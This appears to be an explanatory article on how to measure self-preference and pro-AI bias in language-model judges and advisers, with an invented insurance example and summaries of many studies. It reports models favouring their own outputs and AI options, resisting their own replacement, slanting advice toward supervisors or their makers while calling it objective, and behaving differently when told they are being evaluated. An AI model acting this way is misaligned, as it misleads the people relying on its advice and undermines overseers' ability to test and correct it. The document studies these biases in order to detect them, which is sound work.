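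Researchers reran the experiments of four earlier studies, including those by Panickssery and colleagues and Chen and colleagues, using 37,448 comparisons. Only 10.4% of the self-preference they measured exceeded the control.

The 10.4% figure is a plain average over 50 combinations of model and task. Across them, judges gave their own inferior answers an average probability of about 39%, about 5 points more than they gave the control answers. The average leaves out four results on news summaries, all negative, and including them would reduce it to about 6.5%. Negative results also cancel positive ones in the average, so it does not mean every judge has a small bias. Of all 54 results, 28 were significantly above zero and 21 were zero or below.

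| Judge | Task | Votes for its own inferior answer | Votes for another model's inferior answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Following instructions | 49.8% | 50.0% | −0.2 points |
| Gemma-2-9B | Following instructions | 43.5% | 20.6% | +22.9 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Maths | 21.4% | 25.2% | −3.8 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Factual questions | 65.4% | 42.1% | +23.3 points |
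| Qwen2.5-72B | Maths | 54.1% | 34.1% | +20.0 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Factual questions | 62.0% | 42.7% | +19.3 points |
| GPT-4 | News summaries | 49.2% | 67.0% | −17.8 points |

Qwen2.5-0.5B, the smallest model, is the clearest case of poor judgement without a preference for AI. It chose the worse answer about half the time, whoever had written it. Without the control, it would have looked more biased than Gemma-2-9B, which had a real preference of 23 points.

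The same reversal happened on programming tasks. Qwen2.5-3B gave its own faulty code a 50% chance, while Qwen2.5-72B gave its own only 26%. With the control subtracted, the smaller model showed no self-preference and the larger one showed a self-preference of 10 points, the most of any model on those tasks.

An effect remained for seven of the eleven models on factual questions, seven on programming, and only two on maths. It also remained for all three models that judged translations and truthfulness. In the Qwen family, self-preference on factual questions rose steadily with size, from 3 points for the 3B model to 19 for the 72B model. The earlier finding that stronger models favour their own mistakes more therefore still holds here, although the effect is much smaller than in the raw rates.

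The control also matters when testing a remedy. Chen and colleagues found that judges picked their own wrong answers less often when they reasoned before giving a verdict. For Qwen2.5-32B on maths, the rate fell from 71% to 56%. With the control, the benefit was inconsistent. When Qwen2.5-7B reasoned first, the rate at which it voted for its own wrong maths answers fell from 50% to 47%, but its self-preference rose from 9 points to 19. The comparison is loose because the two figures come from different numbers of questions, but reasoning can reduce a judge's errors without reducing its preference.

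### How good the control was

The matching is the weakest part of the control. Both inferior answers lost to the same reference, but one may have been much better than the other. On news summaries, the control answers for GPT-4 came from models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.1-405B. If those summaries were better than GPT-4's own, GPT-4 could have chosen them more often for their quality, and its result of −17.8 points would not show a bias against its own summaries.

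Roytburg and colleagues checked how well the control models matched the judges. Judges that often beat the reference tended to have control models that also beat it often (a correlation of 0.85), so the two groups were similar in overall ability. Leaving out control models from the judge's own family made little difference.

The most useful check kept only control answers that reached the same wrong conclusion as the judge's own answer. A model that accepts 12 from anyone would show no preference here, because both answers say 12. Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen2.5-72B still favoured their own answers, by an average of 13, 12 and 8 points across maths, factual and programming questions. The sizes are uncertain, because the averages reported with this check don't always agree with the main results. But a model's agreement with its own conclusion doesn't seem to explain the whole preference.

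On tasks without an answer key, the researchers also used models to determine which answer was better. For several of these tasks, they used the majority verdict of three other models, as *Beyond the Surface* (2025) had done. If those models share a judge's mistaken standards, they may label a good answer as inferior, and the judge's vote for that answer then counts as an error or goes unnoticed.

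Finally, most of the judges are from 2024 or earlier, so the sizes of these effects are weak evidence about current models. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested some newer judges in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*. The judges assessed whether programs would pass particular tests, and their answers were checked by running the programs. When GPT-5's own program failed a test, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to mark it as passing as it was when an unrelated model's program failed. The ratio was 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and close to 1 for several Gemma and Qwen models.

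GPT-5's failures might simply have been harder to spot. When the programs were grouped by difficulty, measured by how often all twelve judges had misjudged them, GPT-5's ratio was still between 7 and 15 in three of the four bands. For gpt-oss-120B, another OpenAI model, the ratio fell from 6 overall to about 1 in the hardest band, so difficulty explained much of its apparent bias. However, the ratio doesn't measure how common the errors are. GPT-5's verdicts were right 97% of the time, and a ratio of 20 could mean error rates of 2% and 0.1%.

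### Why changing the judge is not enough

Another way to test for self-preference is to have different models judge the same answer. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight current models answer 620 questions from practising doctors, then rank all eight answers to each. On average, a model placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other seven models placed it. The difference was 2.94 positions for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.32 for Qwen 3.8 27B.

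Every judge ranked the same answer, so a model didn't appear biased just because it wrote good answers. But we can't tell from this comparison whether the model or the other judges ranked the answer correctly. The doctors' review that could settle this is unfinished. A model that considers side effects important will probably mention them in its answer and reward answers that mention them. It would then rank its own answer highly because of its medical standards, which might be better or worse than those of the other models.

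Human ratings don't necessarily solve this. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) takes a judge's preference for a related model's answers, subtracts the preference of human raters, and then subtracts the same excess for six control judges. If *J*, *C* and *H* are the preferences of the judge, the control judges and the humans on the same pairs, the result is

(*J* − *H*) − (*C* − *H*) = *J* − *C*.

The human ratings cancel out, so the result shows how much the judge differs from other models without showing how accurate it is.

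Comparing different advisers has a more serious flaw when the advice is about AI, because they may all share the same preference. If every available adviser favours AI by 10 points, the comparison will show no preference. The reviewer should therefore have the same adviser assess different options.

### Offering the insurer an outside contractor

The control has to be an option without AI. If it were another AI system, subtracting one result from the other would remove any preference the adviser has for AI in general.

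Suppose the insurer finds an outside contractor whose employees handle claims without AI. In this invented example, the contractor makes as many errors as the AI system did on each of the 80 claim types where the insurer's staff were as good or better. The insurer gives the adviser the same kind of information about the contractor that the adviser had about the AI system, and asks it to choose between the contractor and the insurer's staff.

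| | Picked the contractor over staff | Picked staff over the contractor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked AI over staff | 30 | 16 | 46 |
| Picked staff over AI | 6 | 28 | 34 |
| Total | 36 | 44 | 80 |

The adviser picked the contractor for 36 types, so it would probably have made about that many wrong picks whether or not the alternative was AI. The other 10 are specific to AI:

46 − 36 = 10 picks, or 57.5% − 45% = 12.5 points.

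Most of the adviser's wrong picks can therefore be explained without a preference for AI. They still harm the insurer, which would send all 46 types to a system that does no better than its staff. But removing the preference would leave most of the problem, because the adviser also picks an inferior contractor so often. It needs better information about claims handling, or it needs to be replaced.

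The figure of 10 picks is also uncertain. The adviser changed its choice on 22 types, 16 in AI's favour and 6 in the contractor's, which gives a margin of error of about nine picks either way. Repeating the test with several contractors would help show whether the adviser was reacting to AI or to something about this firm.

The insurer could run the same comparison on the 120 types where AI was better, using a contractor as good as the AI system. The adviser passed over AI for only 6 of these. If the adviser passed over an equally good contractor for 20, that would be further evidence that it prefers AI.

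The 10 picks don't reveal the adviser's motive, because mistaken beliefs about AI are specific to AI too.

### What makes a control fair

The contractor must be worse than the staff by about the same amount as AI is, and not merely worse. If staff err on 6% of claims, AI on 7% and the contractor on 12%, even an adviser with no preference would reject the contractor more often. Other differences can also distort the result:

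| Fault in the control | Effect on the measured preference for AI |
|---|---|
| The contractor makes more errors than AI | Too high |
| The contractor makes fewer errors than AI | Too low |
| The contractor costs more or works more slowly | Too high, if the adviser considers cost or speed |
| The contractor uses AI, or the adviser assumes it does | Too low |
| The adviser has a detailed record for AI but only a brief description of the contractor | Could be too high or too low |

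The fourth fault resembles a problem with related models. Pombal and colleagues left models from the judge's own family out of their comparison group because a judge may favour those too. GPT-5 was 12 times as likely to pass a failing program from gpt-oss-120B, a related model, as one from an unrelated model. With gpt-oss-120B as the only control, GPT-5's ratio of 20 would have fallen below 2.

An average control can also be unfair. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared answers that two other models had scored as nearly equal. It measured how often each judge chose its own answer in both presentation orders, then subtracted how often the judge chose a given answer when neither was its own. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer 74% of the time against a baseline of 43%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own 19% of the time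 against 42%. Of the 20 models, eight favoured themselves, nine favoured others and three showed little difference.

The researchers argue that subtracting the baseline removes general preferences for length or style, but it does so only if the judge's own answers are typical in those respects. If LongCat writes unusually long answers and rates long answers highly no matter who wrote them, part of its 31-point excess comes from a preference for length. In the insurer's case, the descriptions of AI and the contractor should therefore match in length, tone and detail.

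The reviewer also needs to check that the adviser is able to judge. In the same study, Llama-3.2-3B had a self-preference of almost exactly zero, but it chose its own answer in both orders only 0.7% of the time, the same as the baseline. Its choices depended almost entirely on the order of the answers, which left little room for a preference to appear. Yang and colleagues therefore gave each judge 100 pairs in which one answer was clearly better, and considered it competent only if it chose correctly at least 80% of the time. The insurer could similarly include some types of claim where staff make far fewer errors than AI.

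### Swapping the records

If the insurer can't find a suitable contractor, it can show the adviser invented records and swap them between AI and staff, so that each has the better record in one version. An adviser that is merely bad at comparing records should make the same number of mistakes in both versions.

The betting experiment by Bo and colleagues had this structure. The records were equally easy to read whether the human or the algorithm was better, so general difficulty in reading them can't explain why the 2024 models missed a better human more often than a better algorithm.

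The smaller models were worse at identifying the better predictor, and the gap between their two kinds of error was also wider (47 points, against 29 for the larger models). The effect of a preference therefore depends partly on judgement. A model that can't tell which record is better has more reason to rely on its prior views of humans and algorithms, so better judgement can reduce the effect of a preference without removing it.

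For the same reason, the 10 picks specific to AI apply only to this adviser and these 80 types of claim. The same preference might cause no errors on easier claims and more errors on harder ones. The insurer should run the control on claims roughly as difficult as those it will ask the adviser about.

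## Hiding the AI label and varying the adviser's stake

In the contractor test, the adviser made 10 more wrong picks when the alternative was AI. But AI and the contractor were different options, so a difference that the matching missed could explain part of that gap. The insurer can avoid this problem by keeping the options the same and changing only how the prompt describes them. There are three ways to do this:

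- **Hide the source.** The prompt calls the options "Option 1" and "Option 2" and leaves out anything that reveals which is AI.
- **Swap the source.** The prompt describes the AI option as human and the human option as AI.
- **Change who gains.** The AI option keeps its label, but the prompt varies whether the adviser, its maker or its employer would benefit from the choice.

Hiding or swapping the stated source of a piece of advice measures the *label effect*, the change in a judgement when only the stated source changes. Changing who gains from the advice tests for the adviser's self-interest.

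Suppose the insurer hides the labels and asks again about the 80 types of claim where staff were as good or better. In these invented results, wrong picks of the AI fall from 46 to 35.

| | Picked AI, labels hidden | Picked staff, labels hidden | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked AI, labels shown | 31 | 15 | 46 |
| Picked staff, labels shown | 4 | 30 | 34 |
| Total | 35 | 45 | 80 |

The label therefore accounts for about 11 wrong picks, give or take about eight. The other 35 have other causes, such as poor judgement. The contractor test produced a similar estimate, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because both tests start from the same 46 picks.

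Hiding the label works only if the adviser can't tell which option is AI. The adviser could tell from a record of claims settled in two seconds at three in the morning, for example. The insurer can check by asking the adviser, in a separate session, to guess which option is AI. If the guesses are right much more than half the time, the test wasn't blind.

### Why blind and labelled tests can disagree

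In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran both kinds of test on the same ten models. To keep writing style from revealing the author, they had each model choose 20 story elements from a shared list of 200, and repeat this 30 times. The models then scored every selection from 1 to 7 on four qualities, including originality and coherence.

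Without labels, seven of the ten models gave their own selections a higher average score than other models' selections. The gap was largest for Kimi K2.6, at 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections highly. The researchers therefore adjusted for the quality of each model's selections and the strictness of each judge. An average self-preference of 0.18 points remained, but it fell to almost exactly zero when they left out two judges that had given nearly everything one of two adjacent scores. They also found no significant average self-preference when they kept all ten judges and allowed self-preference to differ between them. But the judges still varied by about half a point around that average, so the result doesn't show that every judge was free of self-preference.

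The researchers then took selections that a judge had scored almost equally and presented each one under two labels, as the judge's own and as another language model's. The "own" label raised scores by between 0.29 points (coherence) and 0.57 points (how much the elements depended on each other), while the true source made no significant difference. All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label, an effect that the blind test alone would have missed.

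Comparing the labelled scores with the unlabelled ones also separates the effects of the two labels. Six judges raised their scores for selections labelled as their own and lowered them for the others. Claude Opus 4.7 only raised scores for selections labelled as its own, and GPT-5.5 only lowered scores for the others. When Chae and colleagues repeated the labelled test with research proposals, the "own" label raised overall scores by 0.20 on a ten-point scale but lowered feasibility scores by 0.12.

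Those labels distinguished one AI from another, whereas Haverals and Martin (2026), in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, compared AI labels with human ones. They took 30 passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a book that retells one trivial incident in many styles, and had GPT-4 write its own version of each. People and models then chose the version that better matched the intended style. In a second study, 14 models wrote the AI versions and also judged them. The table shows how often each group chose the AI-written version.

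| Judges | No labels | Correct labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 556 people | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% |
| 13 models | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% |
| 14 models, second study | 54.5% | 39.9% | 65.7% |

All three groups favoured whatever carried the human label. The difference between the last two columns is 13.7 points for people and 34.3 for the models in the first study. Queneau's prestige might explain some of this, since the original labels named him. But the effect was about as large when Haverals and Martin used the labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", and when they described the AI as award-winning.

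In the second study, the models slightly preferred AI-written passages when the passages were unlabelled, but clearly preferred human-written ones when the passages were correctly labelled. These results are compatible because a blind test measures the reaction to the content, while a labelled test also includes the reaction to the label, which can favour the opposite choice.

*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed an experiment by Laurito and colleagues that found a much stronger preference for the content of AI writing. Five models chose between a human-written and a model-written description of the same product, without being told who wrote each one. Every model chose GPT-4's descriptions between 77% and 95% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time. The models, which include GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B, are now old, but the result suggests a practical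 risk for the insurer. If the AI system's supplier used a model to write its sales material and the claims department wrote its own, the adviser might favour the AI option for its prose. To avoid this, one person should write both descriptions.

If the adviser will see the labels in ordinary use, the labelled test better measures the advice the insurer will get. The blind test helps explain that advice.

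### When a label effect is an error

In one of Haverals and Martin's exercises, the label effect was clearly a mistake. The task was to avoid the letter "e". Queneau's translator did so, but GPT-4 failed nine times. The models chose GPT-4's version in 28.9% of trials when it was correctly labeled as AI and in 63.9% when it was labeled as human. People instead chose it less often under the human label (18.2%, against 38.7%), although each of these two percentages comes from fewer than 40 choices.

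The models' explanations didn't reveal the labels' influence. In the second study, swapping the labels reversed the models' choice in 32.5% of 5,846 pairs of judgements. The stated reasons often reversed as well. When a model discussed rule-following under both sets of labels, that argument switched sides 30% of the time. An adviser that gives sensible reasons for choosing AI might therefore have given the same reasons for choosing staff if the labels had been swapped.

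But the label "AI" can also give the adviser true information that the record leaves out, for example that the system applies the same rule to every claim, or that it struggles with handwritten documents. An adviser that uses such facts correctly will choose better with the label than without it. The insurer should therefore also hide the labels for the 120 types of claim where AI was better. Suppose the results are as follows.

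| | Labels shown | Labels hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly picked AI (of 80) | 46 | 35 |
| Wrongly picked staff (of 120) | 6 | 14 |
| All wrong picks (of 200) | 52 | 49 |
| Excess lean toward AI | 20 points | 10.5 points |

The label added 19 AI picks, 8 right and 11 wrong. Hiding it would nearly halve the excess lean but reduce the total number of mistakes by only three. If the label had instead added 15 right picks and 4 wrong ones, its effect would be just as large, but hiding it would make the advice worse.

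### Swapping job titles

The same question arises with estimates. To test the effect of a title, Trabelsi and colleagues used the 495 pairs of AI and non-AI jobs from their salary experiment. They asked the models to estimate the pay for each job twice, once under its own title and once under the title of the other job in the pair. The occupation, location, industry, year and number of positions stayed the same. For each job they calculated

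*r* = (estimate with the AI title) / (estimate with the other title).

They averaged the logarithms of these ratios, so that a doubling and a halving would cancel out. The AI title raised the estimate by 10.17% (confidence interval 8.99% to 11.35%), while the recorded wages of the AI jobs were only 2.66% higher than those of their matched jobs (1.37% to 4.01%). The excess is

1.1017 / 1.0266 − 1 ≈ 7.3%.

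Swapping the titles shows that the title itself raises the estimates, rather than something else about AI jobs, such as their location. But the increase isn't an error in itself, because a title is good evidence of what a job involves. A human recruiter would also expect a machine learning engineer to earn more than a web developer. Only the comparison with the recorded premium of 2.66% suggests that the models' estimates were too high, and that figure may understate the real premium because the recorded wages are mostly legal minimums.

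Trabelsi and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows what each job would have paid under the other title. They also had to replace the whole title, because too few pairs of titles differed only by a reference to AI. Swapping "software developer" for "lead AI engineer" changes the apparent seniority as well as the field. A useful follow-up would swap in titles from other fashionable fields, such as cybersecurity. If those titles also raised the models' pay estimates by more than their recorded premium, the models would be overrating new technology in general rather than AI in particular.

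### How much any rewording changes an answer

Hiding a label changes the wording of a prompt, and models sometimes change their answers in response to trivial rewording. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 919 medical questions. Paraphrasing a single sentence altered the model's answer 14.1% of the time. Changing the patient's gender altered it 14.9% of the time, which could look like a serious bias on its own, but the difference between the two rates was within the range of chance.

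The results of a label test therefore need to be compared with those of a baseline rewording that keeps the label and the rest of the meaning but changes about as much text. On one question about whether patients could look after themselves at home, the share of answers that changed rose from 6% to 14% as the paraphrases became more extensive. Yang and colleagues used such a baseline to re-examine an earlier study of how gender and writing style affect models' medical decisions. Only 5 of their 120 statistical tests showed an effect beyond the baseline, and none of the five involved gender.

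The method can still detect a real bias. The researchers asked Qwen3-32B whether short biographies described professors or nurses. Making the person female reduced the odds of "professor" by about 40%, but it rarely changed the final answer because the model usually gave one answer a very high probability. The share of changed answers exceeded the baseline by only 0.7 percentage points. If the insurer can obtain the adviser's probabilities, it can detect small label effects more easily from them than from the adviser's final choices. An effect that doesn't exceed the baseline could still be real, because a paraphrase may accidentally change the meaning and make the baseline too high.

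The direction of the changes matters as well as their number. In the insurer's test, hiding the labels changed 19 choices. Suppose a simple rewording changes 12, six in each direction. Most of the 19 changes could then be ordinary instability, but the rewording would leave the number of wrong AI picks at 46, while hiding the labels reduces it to 35. Random sensitivity to wording also explains the job-title result poorly, because it would raise some estimates and lower others. A feature that many AI titles share, such as sounding more senior, could still explain part of that result.

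### Testing whether the adviser favours itself

Like the contractor test, a label test doesn't reveal a motive. To test for self-interest, the insurer can show the adviser the same performance record each time, changing only the kind of system the record belongs to. These results for the 80 types are invented, except for the contractor's figure, which comes from the earlier example.

| Alternative to staff | Wrong picks |
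|---|---|
| The adviser's own model | 47 |
| A rival company's model | 45 |
| Simple software that follows fixed rules | 37 |
| The outside contractor | 36 |

The adviser treats its own model and a rival's almost equally, so it shows little sign of favouring itself. It also treats simple software like the contractor, so it doesn't seem to favour automation. But it picks a rival's model eight more times than it picks simple software with the same record, which suggests a preference for AI as a class. With only 80 types, a gap of eight could still be chance, so the insurer would need more cases to be confident.

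In their audit of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, Dubash and Friedler checked whether each model favored its own maker. The rankings covered coding, mathematics, scientific reasoning, general knowledge and operational work. The average excess in favor of the company's own product was 0.2 positions, equivalent to moving it up one place in one ranking out of five. All three companies' models showed some self-promotion, and OpenAI's showed the most. But the audit didn't vary who stood to gain, so it can't show that self-interest was the cause.

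Such comparisons also depend on the baseline. *DecisionBench* (2026) recorded which of ten other models an AI agent chose to help it with parts of a task. GPT-5.5 chose models from its own company 3.65 times as often as random choice would, though it delegated only 52 times. Gemini-3-Flash chose its own company's models 1.48 times as often as chance, Anthropic's models did so about as often as chance, and Gemini-3.1-Pro did so less often. But random choice is a fair baseline only if all the models are equally good. Agents from other companies also sent a large share of their work to Google's models, so Gemini-3-Flash may have had good reason to choose them. The same reasoning doesn't explain GPT-5.5's choices, because the other companies' agents favoured Google's and Anthropic's models, not OpenAI's.

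### Changing the adviser's identity

Researchers can change an adviser's stake without changing the products. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) did this in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* by giving models a false identity. The instructions correctly identified GPT-4o as ChatGPT in some trials and falsely identified it as Gemini in others. GPT-4o then rated security software and a medical chatbot on a seven-point scale. One version of each product ran on GPT and the other on Gemini.

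Let *q* be how much better a model would rate the product that runs on its true maker's system if identity had no effect. Let *s* be the bonus it gives to whichever product matches its assigned identity. The product on the true maker's system then leads by *q* + *s* under the true identity and by *q* − *s* under the false one. Subtracting the second lead from the first cancels *q*, and half the difference is *s*.

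| Model and product | Lead under true identity | Lead under false identity | Identity bonus *s* |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, security software | +0.12 | −0.28 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4o, medical chatbot | +0.15 | −0.55 | 0.35 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, security software | +0.01 | −0.05 | 0.03 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, medical chatbot | −0.06 | −0.33 | 0.14 |

The bottom row shows why the false identity is useful. Even under its true identity, Gemini rated the GPT-powered chatbot slightly higher than its own product, so a simple comparison would have found no self-preference. But Gemini rated its own product much lower under the false identity, so identity did affect the ratings. The bonus for the security software in the third row is too small to distinguish from chance.

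A model might produce this pattern because it is playing the role in its instructions. Lehr and colleagues therefore repeated half of these tests with an added instruction to be neutral and unbiased. The instruction made almost no difference, which is some evidence against role-play, though a model could fail to follow it for other reasons. The distinction matters less to the insurer, because an adviser that favours a product to play its role still gives biased advice. These models are old, so the effect sizes may not apply to current advisers.

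### Changing what the adviser stands to lose

Migliarini and colleagues varied the stake more directly by asking each model about the same upgrade in two roles, once as the system facing replacement and once as the successor. The share of upgrades that a model opposed in the first role but supported in the second ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for grok-4-fast in its non-reasoning mode. Random inconsistency is an unlikely explanation, because it would produce the opposite reversal about as often, and the opposite reversal was extremely rare.

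The researchers also asked the models to judge the same upgrades from an outsider's position. The successors' decisions mostly matched these outside judgments, but the decisions of systems facing replacement often didn't. The models' main fault was therefore resisting replacement rather than promoting themselves as replacements. An insurer that already uses an AI system should be especially careful about asking that system whether to keep it.

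The beneficiary can also be someone the adviser works for. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) reports 5,757 trials in which models advised a fictional company on investments that cost money immediately and paid off later. The researchers used two sentences to set whether the model reported to the chief executive, the board or an outside auditor. A document showed that the chief executive's bonus depended on hitting an income target, and the researchers varied whether the company was likely to reach it. The reporting line was enough to shift recommendations toward the supervisor's interests, and the models often presented these recommendations as objective business advice.

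This design would suit the insurer example because the AI option can stay the same. One version of the prompt could say that the adviser's maker is paid a fee only if the insurer chooses AI, and another that the maker is paid the same fee either way. If the adviser wrongly recommended AI more often in the first version, a mistaken belief about AI's accuracy would be a poor explanation for the increase.

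The insurer shouldn't rely on developers' promises instead. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models rejects prioritizing Anthropic's interests when helping users, and OpenAI's 2025 rules for its models forbid the assistant from steering users toward its own agenda. But Finke and Casper report in *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) that some AI systems play down controversies about their own creators more than those about other companies.

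### Why a null result may not clear the adviser

An adviser can pass a test for self-interest because it doesn't know which option is its own. Lehr and colleagues first tested GPT-4o through its public website and found a strong self-preference. The model paired positive words with its own name and negative words with Gemini's 98% of the time. Through the programming interface that most researchers use, the figure was 53%, close to chance. The interface hadn't supplied the model's identity. When the researchers added it, the figure rose to 94%. The insurer should therefore test the adviser with the same instructions it will have in ordinary use.

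The adviser may also behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. Migliarini and colleagues added the sentence "This is an evaluation" to the prompts for two versions of Qwen3-30B. The rate of self-serving reversals fell from 33.2% to 19.7% in the version that reasons before answering, but hardly changed in the other. The drop is suggestive at most, because the reasoning version's rate had a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points between runs even without the sentence. Still, the insurer should mix the test cases with ordinary claims and avoid wording that draws attention to the adviser's stake.

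A low rate of reversals can also come from excessive deference. In a version of the test that used real product names and published scores, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted replacement by rivals, including lower-scoring ones, in 51% to 100% of trials. Migliarini and colleagues suggest that it may be too deferential. Such an adviser would show no self-interest but could still recommend the wrong system.

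An adviser that doesn't favour itself may still favour AI as a class. Żatuchin tested for both preferences, using the product descriptions and similar comparisons of film summaries and scientific abstracts. Models chose their own writing over a human's only 1.9 percentage points more often than the general appeal of each writer and the habits of each judge would predict. The confidence interval ran from −0.8 to 4.6 points, so a large preference for their own writing is unlikely. The experiment couldn't detect a preference of three points or less. Yet the same models chose GPT-4's product descriptions over human ones 41 to 59 points more often than people did.

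All five models would have passed an audit that compared only AI products. To detect this kind of preference, the insurer has to include options without AI, as it did with the contractor and the simple software. It should also choose options with similar records, because in Migliarini and colleagues' tests, self-serving reversals were most common when the two systems' scores were less than two points apart and became rarer as the gap widened.

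## Using human experts as the comparison

An insurer that hasn't run a year-long trial can still find out whether its adviser favours AI more than competent people do. It gives the adviser and the people the same descriptions of the options, asks them to choose, and compares how often each picks AI. This *human baseline* measures how much their opinions differ, but how far the adviser is wrong also depends on how good the people's judgement is.

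Suppose the insurer asks a panel of claims managers to choose an option for each of its 200 types of claim, without telling them which option is AI. In this invented example they pick AI for 110 types. The adviser picked it for 160, and the trial found it better for 120. The adviser's excess over the managers is therefore 50 types, but its real excess is 40. In general,

adviser − truth = (adviser − experts) + (experts − truth),

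which here is 40 = 50 − 10. Someone who relied on the managers alone would blame the adviser for the 10 types by which the managers fell short.

The comparison is also uneven because the adviser saw the labels when it made those 160 picks. With the labels hidden, it picked AI for 141 types, which is 31 more than the managers and 21 more than the trial supports. Hiding the labels from both makes the comparison fairer, but the gap of 31 still overstates the adviser's error by 10, because the managers picked AI for 10 fewer types than the trial supports.

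### Products, papers and films

In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) tested whether models favour things described by AI, using human choices as a baseline. Żatuchin later reanalysed this experiment. They collected human-written sales listings for 109 products, abstracts of 100 scientific papers and Wikipedia plot summaries of 250 films. Five models wrote their own versions, then chose between the human and AI versions, seeing each pair in both orders. The prompts asked which product to recommend, which paper to include in a literature review, or which film to buy. For the baseline, research assistants compared the human texts with those by GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, without knowing who had written what.

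| Items | AI writer | People chose the AI version | Models chose the AI version | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | GPT-4 | 36% | 89% | +53 points |
| Papers | GPT-4 | 61% | 78% | +17 points |
| Films | GPT-4 | 58% | 70% | +12 points |
| Products | GPT-3.5 | 29% | 66% | +37 points |
| Papers | GPT-3.5 | 49% | 60% | +11 points |
| Films | GPT-3.5 | 57% | 56% | −1 point |

The product results stand out because the models clearly preferred the AI versions and people clearly rejected them. For GPT-4's abstracts and film summaries, people also leaned toward the AI version, though less than the models did.

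Laurito and colleagues employed only 13 assistants for the human baseline, six for each kind of item, and call it preliminary. If the six judged equal numbers of pairs, replacing one who never picked the AI version with one who always did would raise the human average by about 17 percentage points. That would close the gap between humans and models for papers or films, but the gap for GPT-4's product descriptions would remain even after three such replacements.

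The assistants could also say they had no preference. An early version of the paper counted those answers as not choosing AI. If the published figures do the same, and people had no preference for 10% of pairs, counting half of those pairs as choosing AI would raise the human figures by 5 points. This would remove nearly half of the 12-point gap for films but make little difference to the gap for products.

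Another flaw works in the opposite direction. Models often pick whichever text comes first, or whichever comes second, regardless of content. In the runs that Żatuchin could check, order alone typically decided 40% of items. Since the models saw each pair in both orders, those choices split evenly and pull the result toward 50%. If order decides a share *d* of items, and the AI version wins a share *t* of the rest, the observed share is

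*d*/2 + (1 − *d*)*t*.

If *d* were 40%, the 70% for films would mean the AI version won 83% of the choices that depended on content. People may have similar habits, so the gap might not grow by as much.

### Could the models be better shoppers?

The early version of *AI AI Bias* (2024) covered only products and papers. Laurito, Davis and colleagues concluded that the product experiment showed discrimination against humans, but they called the paper experiment inconclusive. People preferred the human-written product listings, so the AI listings didn't seem to contain signs of quality that a person could recognise. But people leaned toward GPT-4's abstracts, so models might simply write better ones. An abstract is also a sample of a paper's style, so its prose is more relevant to the choice than a sales listing's.

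The researchers also admitted that the product result wasn't proof, because the models might be "superhuman" shoppers that notice things people miss. The published version addresses this possibility by assuming that human preference is a plausible upper limit on how much the AI prose could legitimately count. *Reply to Yu et al* (Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues, 2025), a response to a critical letter, defines the bias as the amount by which models' preference for AI text exceeds people's. It acknowledges that the conclusion depends on treating the human assistants' opinions as ground truth.

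For products, a better argument doesn't depend on the assistants. Both descriptions in a pair were of the same product, so even a superhuman shopper had no better product to find. The models had written theirs from a list of features that GPT-4 extracted from the human listing. Such a shopper might take polished prose as a sign of a reliable seller, but people would probably do so too. The models' strong preference for AI-written descriptions is therefore hard to defend as good judgment about products.

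The experiment doesn't measure how much a buyer would lose from this preference, because both descriptions are of the same product. To measure the loss, researchers could pair an AI-written description of a slightly worse product with a human-written description of a better one, then widen the difference in quality until the model picked the better product.

The results for papers are harder to interpret. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) found that human raters tended to prefer scientific text that a model had revised, especially for clarity and excitement, though they preferred the original in a substantial share of cases. Some of the models' preference for AI abstracts may therefore be a reasonable response to clearer writing. But a clear abstract is a weak reason to choose one paper over another for a literature review.

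### Tests with newer models

The newest models that Laurito and colleagues tested, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, date from 2024. Żatuchin's reanalysis confirmed the main finding, but it used the same choices, so it can't show what current models would do. Newer studies have used different material, so they are related tests rather than replications.

*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) compared 100 short stories that people had posted on Reddit with 100 by five recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. People and one open-weight model rated the stories on 11 qualities, such as originality and fluency, without knowing who had written them. People rated the AI stories significantly higher than the human ones on only two qualities, authenticity and elaboration, while the open-weight model rated them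 significantly higher on all 11.

Counting significant results makes the disagreement between people and the model look larger than it was. Averaged over the 11 qualities, people rated the AI stories 0.14 points out of 5 higher than the human stories, and the model rated them 0.40 points higher, a difference of about a quarter of a point. On creativity, the gaps were almost equal, at 0.11 for people and 0.10 for the model. But the model gave every AI story full marks for creativity and human stories an average of 4.90, so it had little room to show a larger preference. Although the AI and human stories were written for different prompts, this matters less for comparing the judges, who rated the same stories.

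*LitReview Arena* (2026) found a stronger reversal when it compared drafts of literature reviews. Experts ranked the human drafts first, but a Qwen model rated them far below GPT-5.2's for overall usefulness. The human drafts scored 310 and GPT-5.2's scored 2,490 on the Elo scale, a rating system from chess in which a gap that size means the lower-rated side will almost certainly lose. The model agreed with the experts moderately well on whether a draft covered the expected papers, but much less on whether the sources supported its claims. It may therefore have scored fluent writing as if it were sound analysis.

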